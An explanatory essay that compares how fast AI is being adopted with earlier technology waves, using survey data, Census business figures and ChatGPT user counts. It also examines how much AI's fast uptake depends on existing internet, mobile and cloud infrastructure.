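# The pace of AI progress compared with earlier technology waves, and how far it rests on the internet, mobile phones and the cloud

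## What is being claimed, and what does "faster" measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means large computer models that learn from huge collections of text, images and code, and can then answer questions, write, program and carry out tasks. Many people who build, invest in or study these models believe that AI is advancing and spreading faster than any earlier technology. They often say this is because the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing (computing power that customers rent from distant data centers) already existed, so AI could reach people on devices they owned and grow on machines that other businesses had paid for. Some add that the progress compounds, a word that people in the field use in at least three ways.

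Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another. A chatbot can quickly reach hundreds of millions of people because they all own phones, even if the model behind it is not improving at a record rate. A model can also improve very fast while few firms find a use for it.

### The BOND report

The best-known statement of the whole case is *Trends* (Meeker, Simons and colleagues, 2025), a 339-slide deck that the investment firm BOND published on May 30, 2025. Its lead author, Mary Meeker, had written widely read surveys of the internet business since the 1990s. The deck calls the pace and scope of change "indeed unprecedented, as supported by the data". According to Semafor's article about the deck, *‘Queen of the internet’ sees unprecedented shift to AI* (2025), Meeker used the word "unprecedented" 51 times.

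The deck's argument is roughly that people took up ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, faster than earlier products, and did so in most parts of the world at once, whereas the internet started in the United States and spread outward over decades. It also says that the data and computing power that go into the models more than double every year, the price of running a model is falling, and the largest technology companies are raising their spending to match. On this account, ChatGPT could spread quickly because the internet already connected 5.5 billion people, which is why the deck says that "AI is a compounder – on internet infrastructure".

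BOND makes its money by investing in technology companies. On the last slide, it discloses that it owns or has owned significant stakes in some of the companies it cites, and that it takes no view on the accuracy of its sources. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but they are best checked against the original sources. Most come from Epoch AI (a research group that keeps data on AI models), Stanford University, the United Nations' telecommunications agency and company announcements.

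One BOND slide shows ChatGPT growing eightfold to 800 million weekly users in 17 months. BOND estimated the 800 million from remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a TED talk in April 2025. The 17 months cover only the rise from about 100 million users; reaching 800 million took 29 months from launch. Semafor then reported that ChatGPT had gained 800 million users in 17 months, which leaves out the first year. The growth is remarkable by either measure, but a comparison with the telephone or the PC has to start from the same point for each technology. A footnote to BOND's chart of world output since the year 1000 also wrongly expands the unit GK$ as "Gross Knowledge Dollars" and explains it as a measure of what an idea is worth to a business. GK$ stands for Geary–Khamis dollars, a unit that economists use to compare output across countries at common prices.

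### The earlier waves, and electricity

A technology wave is the period in which a new technology spreads through society. The waves usually compared with AI are the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone (above all the smartphone) and the cloud. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) dates the PC wave from the late 1970s, the internet from the late 1980s and mobile from the late 1990s, and counts AI as the fourth revolution in fifty years. One pattern he lists as common to them is that "Each wave builds on the previous". The cloud is harder to class as a wave. Makrehchi treats it as something AI draws on rather than as a separate wave, and a Morgan Stanley chart in the BOND deck similarly places it under "enabling infrastructure". Households never bought the cloud as they bought PCs, so its spread shows up in firms' spending and in services that people use without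 knowing where the servers are.

Economists prefer a longer comparison, with electricity, which they call a general-purpose technology. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined such a technology as one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and makes it easier to invent and produce other new things. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its examples.

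Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have all three characteristics to some extent, so a general-purpose technology differs from an ordinary one only in degree. They also observe that prompting inventions is in a sense a form of spreading widely, since invention is itself a sector that a technology can spread to. This matters more for AI than it did for electric motors, because AI is now spreading into AI research.

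### Four things that "pace" can mean

Most "fastest ever" headlines are about take-up, the share of people or firms that use a technology at a given date, but the numbers behind them are often not shares. Makrehchi, who calls AI the fastest-diffusing technology in human history, compares a percentage for the internet (about half the world's population by 2018) with a head count for AI ("hundreds of millions" of users). He also mentions billions more who meet AI indirectly, inside search engines and office software, though it is not obvious that reading an AI summary above search results counts as adopting AI. Surveys that ask people and firms what they use are a better basis for measuring take-up.

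Another measure is technical performance, or how well the technology does its job. For a chip, this might be calculations per second. For an AI model, it is usually a score on a set of tests or the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Charts of AI progress often show training compute instead, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. Training compute is an input, and Meeker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it does not measure performance directly, though the two are usually correlated.

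Another measure is price, meaning what a user pays for a fixed amount of something, such as a kilowatt-hour, a megabyte of memory or a 75-word answer. Price comparisons depend heavily on where each series begins. The BOND deck plots the price of a ChatGPT answer against those of electricity and computer memory from a common "year 0", but this is the first year with data for each technology, which may not be the year it appeared.

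Spending differs from the other measures because it is a cost, not an achievement. By BOND's count, six large American technology companies spent $212 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, 63% more than the year before. Such a jump can mean that investors see progress speeding up, or equally that each further step has become more expensive.

A technology can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity with information technology (IT) in the United States. To put the two on the same clock, they started each era when the technology had reached one percent of use in the median industry, which gave 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT. On price there was no contest. Relative to consumer prices in general, and with allowance for rising quality, the price of computers fell by a factor of 10,000 between 1960 and the end of the century; electricity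 had become cheaper by a factor of 10. Yet American firms took up IT more slowly than they had taken up electricity, and households bought PCs only about as fast as they had once connected to the grid. (The figures for firms are not quite like for like, since they give electricity's share of factory horsepower and IT's share of the capital stock.)

Jovanovic and Rousseau found the household result puzzling. They suggest that the main barrier for PCs was the difficulty of learning to use one. They also suggest that IT may have spread slowly because prices were falling so quickly that buyers could save money by waiting. If that is right, rapid progress on price helped slow adoption, and there is no reason to expect the different kinds of pace to move together.

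Semafor summarized the BOND deck as showing that AI adoption far outpaces that of earlier technologies, while AI's financial returns still lag behind theirs. The deck estimates that OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and spent $5 billion on computing.

### S-curves and doubling times

Take-up usually follows an S-curve. A few enthusiasts come first, then most people within a fairly short period, then the stragglers, and the line flattens as it nears a ceiling. The standard formula is

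share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ the date at which take-up reaches half the ceiling, and r the initial growth rate. While the share is small, growth is close to exponential. After that the percentage growth rate falls steadily, in proportion to the room that remains. Simple arithmetic leads to the same place: if use doubles every year from 5% of the population, it reaches 10, 20, 40 and then 80%, and a fifth doubling is impossible.

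This makes early comparisons unreliable. Data from the steep lower part of the curve give very little indication of K, so a product that will level off at a fifth of the population can look just like one that will reach everybody. The curves can also differ considerably in shape. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity's spread through American industry stopped accelerating around 1905, eleven years after their starting date, and flattened out by about 1929, while IT's spread kept accelerating until about 1997, twenty-six years after its starting date.

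Quantities with no ceiling nearby, such as training compute, are easier to describe by a doubling time: how long the quantity takes to double at its present rate of growth. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity doubles 12/d times in a year, so

annual factor = 2^(12/d)

Moore's law is usually given as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 24 months, which multiplies the number by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, each year. A doubling time of seven months gives an annual factor of 3.3, and 3.6 months gives 10. Halving a doubling time squares the annual factor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported the 3.6-month doubling time for AI time horizons on mostly software tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Over three years, the three doubling times multiply a quantity by about 2.8, 35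 and 1,024.

Percentage growth rates this high are easy to misread. Growth of 360% a year means multiplying by 4.6 each year, because the increase is added to the original amount. The table converts some of the growth rates reported by Meeker and colleagues.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train language models | fifteen years to 2025 | 360% | 4.6 | 5.5 months |
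| Data used to train language models | fifteen years to 2025 | 260% | 3.6 | 6.5 months |
| Compute gains from better algorithms | 2014–2023 | 200% | 3.0 | 7.6 months |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 150% | 2.5 | 9.1 months |
| Capital spending of six US technology companies | 2014–2024 | 21% | 1.2 | 44 months |

All rows except the last come from Epoch AI. Every row describes an input to AI, and inferring from these rates how fast the models themselves improve requires separate evidence.

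### Three senses of "compounding"

*Building on earlier technology* means that each wave makes the next one cheaper or quicker to start. For example, a chatbot company's customers already have phones and broadband.

*Proportional growth* means that a quantity grows by a steady percentage, like money at interest.

*Self-feeding growth* means progress raises the percentage rate of further progress, for instance because better AI models help researchers build the next ones sooner.

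Proportional growth and self-feeding growth are the easiest to confuse, because both produce a line that bends upward. Under proportional growth, the doubling time stays constant, for example at twelve months. When growth feeds on itself and nothing holds it back, each doubling takes less time than the last, say twelve months, then nine, then under seven. Doubling times can still mislead, because a burst of investment shortens them without any help from AI, and a real feedback loop can leave them steady if the remaining problems get harder as fast as the tools improve. Cotra (2026) discusses self-feeding growth in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where she reasons from the condition "If acceleration compounds". METR (2026) tries to measure the acceleration inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

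The BOND slides on "Technology Compounding" use "compounding" to mean both building on earlier technology and proportional growth. The first chart shows world output over a thousand years, with inventions from the printing press to the cloud marked along the curve. The next, from Morgan Stanley, shows computing cycles, from about a million mainframes to more than four billion mobile devices and, in the AI era, a projected "tens of billions" of units. Both suggest that technologies build on one another. The heading then changes to "AI Technology Compounding" and the subject becomes proportional growth, with yearly percentages for data, compute, algorithms and supercomputers on successive slides. The words "Led To" join each of these slides to the next, as though growth in data had caused the growth in compute, and so on, but the charts plot each series separately and contain no test of whether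 one drove another. The sequence ends by returning to the first meaning, with the line about internet infrastructure.

The deck describes feedback only later, as a "flywheel". In one version, cheaper models lead to more use, which leads to more spending on data centers. That loop could run even if the models' quality stayed the same, provided they kept getting cheaper to run. In another, developers who build applications with AI also produce tools that make the work easier for later developers. This is closer to self-feeding growth, but it speeds up building products with AI, and the deck doesn't measure whether the models themselves improve any sooner as a result.

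## Did people and firms take up AI faster than earlier technologies?

The best evidence on take-up concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images on request, such as ChatGPT. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed its users since 2024 in a way that allows comparison with the PC and the internet. Their working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024, revised February 2025) describes the method.

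### A survey modeled on one from 1984

In October 1984, the US government added questions about computers to the Current Population Survey, its large monthly household survey. Interviewers asked people with jobs, "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?" Bick and colleagues asked about generative AI, keeping the wording and structure as close as they could.

The economists ran their survey online through Qualtrics, a commercial company that recruits from a panel of about 15 million people. The August and November 2024 waves collected 10,343 responses from adults aged 18 to 64. The panel isn't a random sample of the population, so they set quotas for age, education, income and other traits, dropped people who had rushed, and weighted the remaining answers to match the official survey. They also put the questions to a different online panel in December 2024 and got very similar rates.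 People who join online panels may still be quicker to try new software than others of the same age and occupation, and weighting can't correct for that. The results did agree with surveys of ChatGPT use that people could answer without internet access, which is some reassurance.

In the 2025 version, 26% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2024, and 39% of all respondents used it at work or elsewhere. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their jobs. Younger, better-educated and higher-paid workers were early users of both technologies, but women used computers more than men did (many were secretaries), while men use AI more. Bick and colleagues concluded that workers had taken up AI "as fast as" the PC, and that overall take-up, including use outside work, had been faster than for either the PC or the internet.

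*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in *Management Science* in 2026, concludes that AI adoption at work was "faster than" that of the PC, whereas an earlier version had found the two about equal. Both versions describe late 2024, so later growth can't explain the change. The estimates for that period rose from nearly 40% to 45% for use of any kind, and from 23% to 27% for workers who had used AI in the previous week. Because these revisions were only a few points, either description is defensible for 2024.

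Bick and colleagues now repeat the survey every quarter, and the later results, published by the St. Louis Fed, are harder to dispute. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs was 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024, dipped to 31.0%, and then rose every quarter to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* rose from 44.6% to 61.8% over the same period. Both rates gained about ten percentage points in the latest year and show no sign yet of flattening.

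Gallup's figures are close to these. Half of the 23,717 employees it surveyed in February 2026 used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). But *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a November 2026 summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports that one of the three surveys it follows, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, recently found a decrease in use at work.

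### Where the clock starts

Bick and colleagues count from each technology's first mass-market product, which makes ChatGPT the starting point for AI. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the "first usable product" instead. For AI they choose GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. They date the PC from 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale; the commercial internet from 1995; and electricity from 1896, when a transmission line first carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo.

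The table gives the shares of American workers that Esposito and Zhang collected, with the years counted both ways. The second date for the PC is 1981, when the IBM PC came out. They give only one date for the internet, so its two columns are the same.

| Technology used at work | Survey date | Share of workers | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
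| Computer | 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computer | 1989 | 37% | 12 | 8 |
| Computer | 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 1997 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Internet | 2000 | 26% | 5 | 5 |
| Internet | 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI | mid-2024 | 33% | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI | spring 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3½ |

Counting from GPT-2, generative AI reached 45% of workers by year seven. The internet reached about the same share at a similar age, while the computer took sixteen years. By this measure, AI has spread much faster than the PC but no faster than the internet. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread quickly at work, but not at an unprecedented rate.

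If we count from ChatGPT's release, AI adoption reached 45% in three and a half years. Internet adoption was between 16% and 26% at the same age, so AI is now far ahead of the internet's pace.

AI's faster uptake than the PC hardly depends on the starting point, as long as both are counted from the same stage. About four years passed between the first usable product and the mass-market one in both cases, so counting from either puts AI at 45% of workers and computers at 25% at roughly equal ages. The result also holds when counting from the scientific breakthroughs that Esposito and Zhang name, the microprocessor in 1971 and the image-recognition program AlexNet in late 2012. Computers reached 25% of workers after thirteen years, and AI reached 45% after thirteen and a half. Mixing the stages, for instance by starting AI at AlexNet and computers at the IBM PC, could still make the two appear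 equally fast.

The disagreement is therefore about the internet, and about which AI product corresponds to the internet of 1995. ChatGPT seems a better match than GPT-2, which programmers downloaded to experiment with and few office workers ever used. Counting from 2022 leaves out GPT-2, much as counting from 1995 leaves out the internet's long earlier use in universities and government laboratories. The internet series also jumps from 26% to 42% in a single year, a rise large enough to suggest that the two surveys did not measure quite the same thing.

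Esposito and Zhang find a similar ranking at home. On their timeline, 39 to 45% of adults used generative AI at years five and six. Internet access reached that share of households at year five, PC ownership at year 22 and electric service at year 26. However, the AI figure counts individual users, while the others count households, so a household with one computer counts as having a PC even if only a teenager uses it.

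A bigger difference is what a "yes" means. In 1984 it usually meant that an employer had bought an expensive machine for the worker to use. A worker in 2026 can truthfully say yes after asking a free chatbot a few questions on a phone bought for other reasons. Bick and colleagues suggest that low cost and ease of use may explain why AI spread faster than computers outside work.

### Firms

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. The main source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, and by October 2025 about 10% had. The figure reached 24% by October 2026, but most of the apparent jump in late 2025 came from a change in the survey's question about AI use.

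Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this left out simple tasks like drafting emails. The new question covered use "in any of its business functions", and the share of businesses reporting AI use immediately rose to about 17%. Allen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared the old and new answers by industry in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services. This difference makes sense because a factory can use AI in its marketing office without using it to make anything, while a law firm that drafts documents with AI is using it to produce what it sells.

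The share of all US employer businesses using AI, as measured by the broader question, has continued to grow. It rose by about two fifths, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation by the health-care consultancy Kent Applied.

Census changed the question again on October 19, 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), a software developer, wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* whether the new wording would affect the answers. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so it has made little visible difference so far.

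A few months of data on AI adoption can mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a graph of Census figures in which AI use at large companies appeared to be falling, from around 14% to 12%. Some readers took it as a sign that the boom had peaked. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI on a broader survey question, up from around 30% in February.

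This is hard to compare with earlier waves. Esposito and Zhang put the 24% of firms beside the 25% of workers who used computers in 1984, but a firm can count as a user when only one of its employees uses AI. They also note that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line, but that is a share of horsepower, not of firms. If Jovanovic and Rousseau are right that American firms took up information technology more slowly than electricity, AI could spread faster than computers did and still be slower than electricity.

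Other published figures for firms are much higher than the Census figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers are not a random sample of American firms.

Allen compared three surveys from late 2025 and found even wider differences. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and, based on executives' answers to the Atlanta Fed, 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks firm size probably explains most of this. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI the most, and they make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, so they affect a count of workers far more than a count of firms.

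*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, suggests that firm size explains less than this. It weights the Census answers by employment for nearly the same months, which raises the share from 18% to only 32%. That closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' figure. The rest must come mainly from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Allen suggests that senior managers may now feel pressure to say their companies use AI.

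### Counting ChatGPT's users

Most headlines about AI adoption come from OpenAI's own user numbers. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product leads. A month later, the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported the same total and said more than 100 million of these users pay. The total equals about one in seven people worldwide, although some people have more than one account.

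The 17 months of eightfold growth in the BOND deck start in November 2023, when Altman told OpenAI's first developer conference that ChatGPT had reached 100 million weekly users, as Verdict reported at the time. Semafor and at least two other publications missed that starting point. The business site SaaStr says ChatGPT went from "0 to 800MM" in 17 months, and MediaCat's *AI* dates the 17 months from October 2022 to April 2025, which is 30 months and starts before ChatGPT existed.

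The end point of 800 million users in April 2025 is doubtful too. OpenAI reported just over 400 million weekly users in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and in April Altman suggested only that about one in ten people used its systems and that the number of users had doubled within weeks. The company formally announced 800 million weekly users in October (Appetizer Mobile, 2025). If ChatGPT had already reached that number in April, its user base would not have grown over the next six months, so the April estimate was probably too high. On the announced figures, ChatGPT took 34 months from launch to reach 800 million, and the eightfold rise from 100 million took 23 months.

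That is a doubling about every eight months. Over the following 13 months, the number of weekly users grew by half, a doubling time of about 22 months. ChatGPT added roughly 30 million weekly users a month in both periods, so growth did not slow in absolute numbers. Since late 2023, growth has been closer to linear than exponential, with an unusually fast stretch in the fall of 2026.

ChatGPT still grew remarkably fast for a single product. It reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch, while Facebook took eight and a half years from its own launch to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Facebook's figure counted monthly users, and a billion monthly users is easier to reach than a billion weekly ones, so a like-for-like comparison would favor ChatGPT even more.

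### How much people use it

We can learn little about the economy from fast take-up if people use the technology only occasionally. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every workday, according to figures from Bick and colleagues reproduced by Allen. Gallup found that 13% used AI daily in February 2026. Some workers also use it only briefly. In the 2024 surveys, about a third of workers who used AI on a given day spent an hour or more with it, and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes.

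Executives don't use AI much either. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Bick and colleagues estimate the effect on output by asking users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the results up to the second quarter of 2026 and those from the third quarter of 2024.

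| Measure | 2024, third quarter | 2026, second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.6% | 2.2% |

All three measures rose, but the time saved grew no faster than the number of users. Dividing the time saved by the share of weekly users gives about 5.7% of working hours per user in 2024 and 5.6% in 2026, or a little over two hours of a forty-hour week in both years. The models improved enormously over that period, yet the average user does not report saving more time. Later users may use AI for less, which would lower the average even if early users now save more. People may also be bad at estimating how long a job would have taken without AI. Still, the result is a little surprising for anyone who expects better models to raise productivity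 quickly.

AI saves a lot of time on individual tasks. According to the same survey, an hour of work with AI saves around 20 minutes. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* cites an experiment in which professional writers using ChatGPT finished about 40% sooner, and field trials in which programmers using an AI assistant submitted about 26% more code changes a week. The total time saved is small because people spend about 94% of their working hours without using AI.

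### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Saving time doesn't necessarily raise output, since workers may spend that time on more work, better work or nothing in particular. Bick and colleagues use a standard model of production to estimate how time savings affect productivity. For early 2025, SmartBrief reports, they estimated that savings of 1.6% of work hours implied labor productivity 1.3% higher than without generative AI. At the same rate of conversion, the 2.2% savings reported in 2026 would imply a gain of about 1.8%, or about half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch. That would matter a great deal if it continued, but it is well within the normal swings of national productivity statistics, so it can't easily be confirmed or ruled out from them.

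Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. A March 2026 working paper from the Atlanta Fed was somewhat more positive. According to TechInformed, it found productivity gains that differ by sector and should strengthen during 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services.

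Most evidence also shows little effect on jobs. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports the answers to a special set of Census questions. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. These percentages presumably cover only firms that use AI, because in the first round, two years earlier, the share reporting a change slightly exceeded the share of all firms using AI. Totals like these could hide losses in particular groups. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

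Esposito and Zhang modelled which AI effects would fit the payroll data. If AI made firms more efficient all at once, hours of paid work would fall by 4.6% within a year, and nothing like that happened. If the same gain arrived over seven years, hours would dip by only 0.23% before recovering, which is too small to see in the data. The data therefore rule out a sudden gain of the size they assumed, but can't distinguish a gradual one from no effect at all.

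### The dynamo, and reasons to expect a shorter wait

Economists have seen this gap between use and results before. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to try to explain why productivity growth remained poor when so many offices had computers. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and factory productivity surged in the decade that followed.

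David's explanation is based on how factories were designed. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to each machine. Buildings had several stories to limit the length of the shafts, and managers placed machines according to how much power they needed. At first, factory owners who bought electric motors replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The gains were larger when each machine had its own motor, because a firm could then put up a lighter single-story building, arrange machines in the order of the work, and shut down one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that was still profitable. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new factories.

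Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that after a model improves, developers still have to turn it into products, people have to try them, and organizations have to change their procedures, training and rules, which they have good reason to do slowly in areas such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades. They also criticize the comparison with the PC because it ignores hours of use and the high price of early computers. They argue that a measure that included both might show that people took up generative AI more slowly than the PC.

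That criticism of the 2024 data is fair, and the later survey waves resolve only part of it. A much larger share of workers now use AI than used the PC at the same stage, but they use it for 6.3% of work hours. The surveys from the 1980s asked whether people used a computer at work, and a secretary with a word processor may well have used it most of the day. The PC could easily be ahead if use were measured in hours.

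People who expect a shorter wait usually argue that AI can do part of the reorganizing itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies need a lot of work to fit a chatbot into their business, but could take on a sufficiently capable AI agent much like a remote employee, who reads the company's documents, joins its calls and uses its existing software. On this view, many firms would skip the stage of adapting their business to chatbots. They would get little from AI for some years and then a great deal quite suddenly, so weak productivity figures today are only weak evidence against this view.

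Historical evidence gives this view limited support. Esposito and Zhang find that the time from breakthrough to first usable product fell from fourteen years for electricity to six years for both computing and AI, while the time from first product to mass standard stayed at about four years. The delay David described comes later, between the mass standard and the productivity gain, and nobody can measure it yet for AI.

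AI researchers have tended to expect a long delay between machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labor. In a large 2023 survey discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, sixty-nine years later. Both dates were much earlier than in the previous survey, and the wording of the questions can shift such answers by a decade or more. The survey also predates most of the progress in AI agents, on which Aschenbrenner's argument depends.

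If agents do shorten the wait, the effect should appear first in a minority of firms. OpenAI's data on its business customers show some sign of this (Capelouto 2026, *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*). In January 2026, the top tenth of firms consumed 2.6 times as much AI output per user as the typical firm. By June the ratio had more than tripled, to 8.3. Firms can waste AI output, so heavy consumption does not necessarily mean higher productivity. But a count of how many firms use AI would not show this widening gap.

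## How much of the fast take-up comes from networks and devices that already existed?

### What a new user had to buy

To try ChatGPT in December 2022, a person needed a phone or computer, an internet connection and an account. Most people who were curious already had the first two, and could sign up for free with an email address or an existing Google or Microsoft account. Nobody had to manufacture, ship or install anything for each new user. OpenAI also didn't have to build data centers before opening to the public, because it rented computing power from Microsoft and could rent more as demand grew. Google had less help when it started in 1998. According to the company's own history (Google, 2006), its founders maxed out their credit cards buying disks and built their first data center in a dorm room.

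A household that wanted a PC in 1984 already had electricity, but it had to buy the computer, a screen and software, and then learn to use them. A household that wanted the internet in 1996 needed a PC, a modem, a telephone line and a subscription. In Singapore in the late 1990s, the main telephone company gave every subscriber an internet account, but only the 59% of households with a PC could use it, according to the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU, 2001). In Uganda in 2000, unlimited access cost $50 a month before telephone charges (ITU, 2000), which over a year came to twice the country's annual output per person.

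Access is now far cheaper in most places. ITU (2026) estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and that a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country. In the least developed countries it still costs 6.1%.

A slide by Meeker and colleagues lists the entry price of four products, in 2024 dollars, and the time each took to reach a million customers or users. Ford's Model T cost $29,330 and took about 2,500 days, while ChatGPT was free and took five days. Price explains only part of the difference. TiVo, an early digital video recorder, cost $945 and took about 1,680 days, but the first iPhone took 74 days at a price not much lower, $756.

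ChatGPT was also free partly because investors paid for it. Phones and broadband already existed, but every answer cost money to compute, and by BOND's estimates OpenAI spent more on computing in 2024 than it earned.

### Searches per person online

BOND's comparison with Google allows a rough correction for the size of the internet. Meeker and colleagues show ChatGPT reaching 365 billion "annual searches" in 2024, its second year, and Google reaching that number in 2009, its eleventh. They call this "5.5x faster". They estimated the ChatGPT figure by multiplying the roughly one billion daily queries that OpenAI reported in December 2024 by 365.

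Google launched when 145 million people were online. By 2024 the number was 5.8 billion, according to ITU's *Year in review 2025*. The table divides each service's use by the number of people online at the time, treating each daily figure as if it had stayed the same for a year.

| Service and date | Time since launch | Queries per day | People online | Queries per person online per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
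| Google, late 1999 | about 1 year | 3 million | 257 million | 4 |
| Google, June 2000 | 21 months | 18 million | 385 million | 17 |
| Google, January 2001 | 28 months | 70 million | 385 million | 66 |
| Google, 2009 | 11 years | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | about 200 |
| ChatGPT, December 2024 | 24 months | 1 billion | 5.8 billion | 63 |

The 2009 count comes from ITU's *The World in 2009* (2009), and the 385 million is a projection ITU made during 2000. On these numbers, ChatGPT reached about 63 queries per internet user after 24 months, and Google passed that level within 28 months. Counting queries per user cuts ChatGPT's lead from nine years to about four months. Most of the gap BOND reported therefore reflects the growth of the internet, which had about fifteen times as many users in 2024 as in 2000.

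The remaining four months are too few to mean much, because the early Google figures are uncertain. The figure of 70 million searches a day comes from a press release by Google (2001), but the later company history gives more than 100 million for the end of 2000. That would be 95 queries per person online, well ahead of ChatGPT. However, only about half of the 70 million searches were made on Google's own site. The rest came through companies such as Yahoo that had licensed its search engine, so Google had also inherited users. Counting only searches on its own site gives 33 per person, which puts ChatGPT clearly ahead.

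The correction may also be too harsh on ChatGPT. The 5.8 billion includes people in China and Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer the service. People online in 2000 were mostly from rich countries and had gone to some trouble to get connected, so they were probably keener to try a new website than the average internet user of 2024. Chatbot queries and searches also aren't directly comparable, because one good answer can replace several searches, while a long conversation can count as a dozen queries.

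Dividing by the number of people online helps explain the speed of take-up, but the right starting point for asking how AI affects society is the total, which was a billion queries a day after two years.

### Users outside North America

Meeker and colleagues also compare how quickly each technology spread abroad. According to their chart, 90% of internet users lived outside North America by year 23, while the ChatGPT app reached that share by year three.

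Here the correction removes the whole gap. The United States and Canada have about 380 million people. Even if all of them were online in 2025, they made up only about 6% of the world's internet users, so an app that spread evenly among internet users would have had about 94% of its users outside North America from the first day. Excluding China and Russia, the figure is about 92%. The ChatGPT app's figure was 90%, so its users were still slightly more concentrated in North America than internet users overall.

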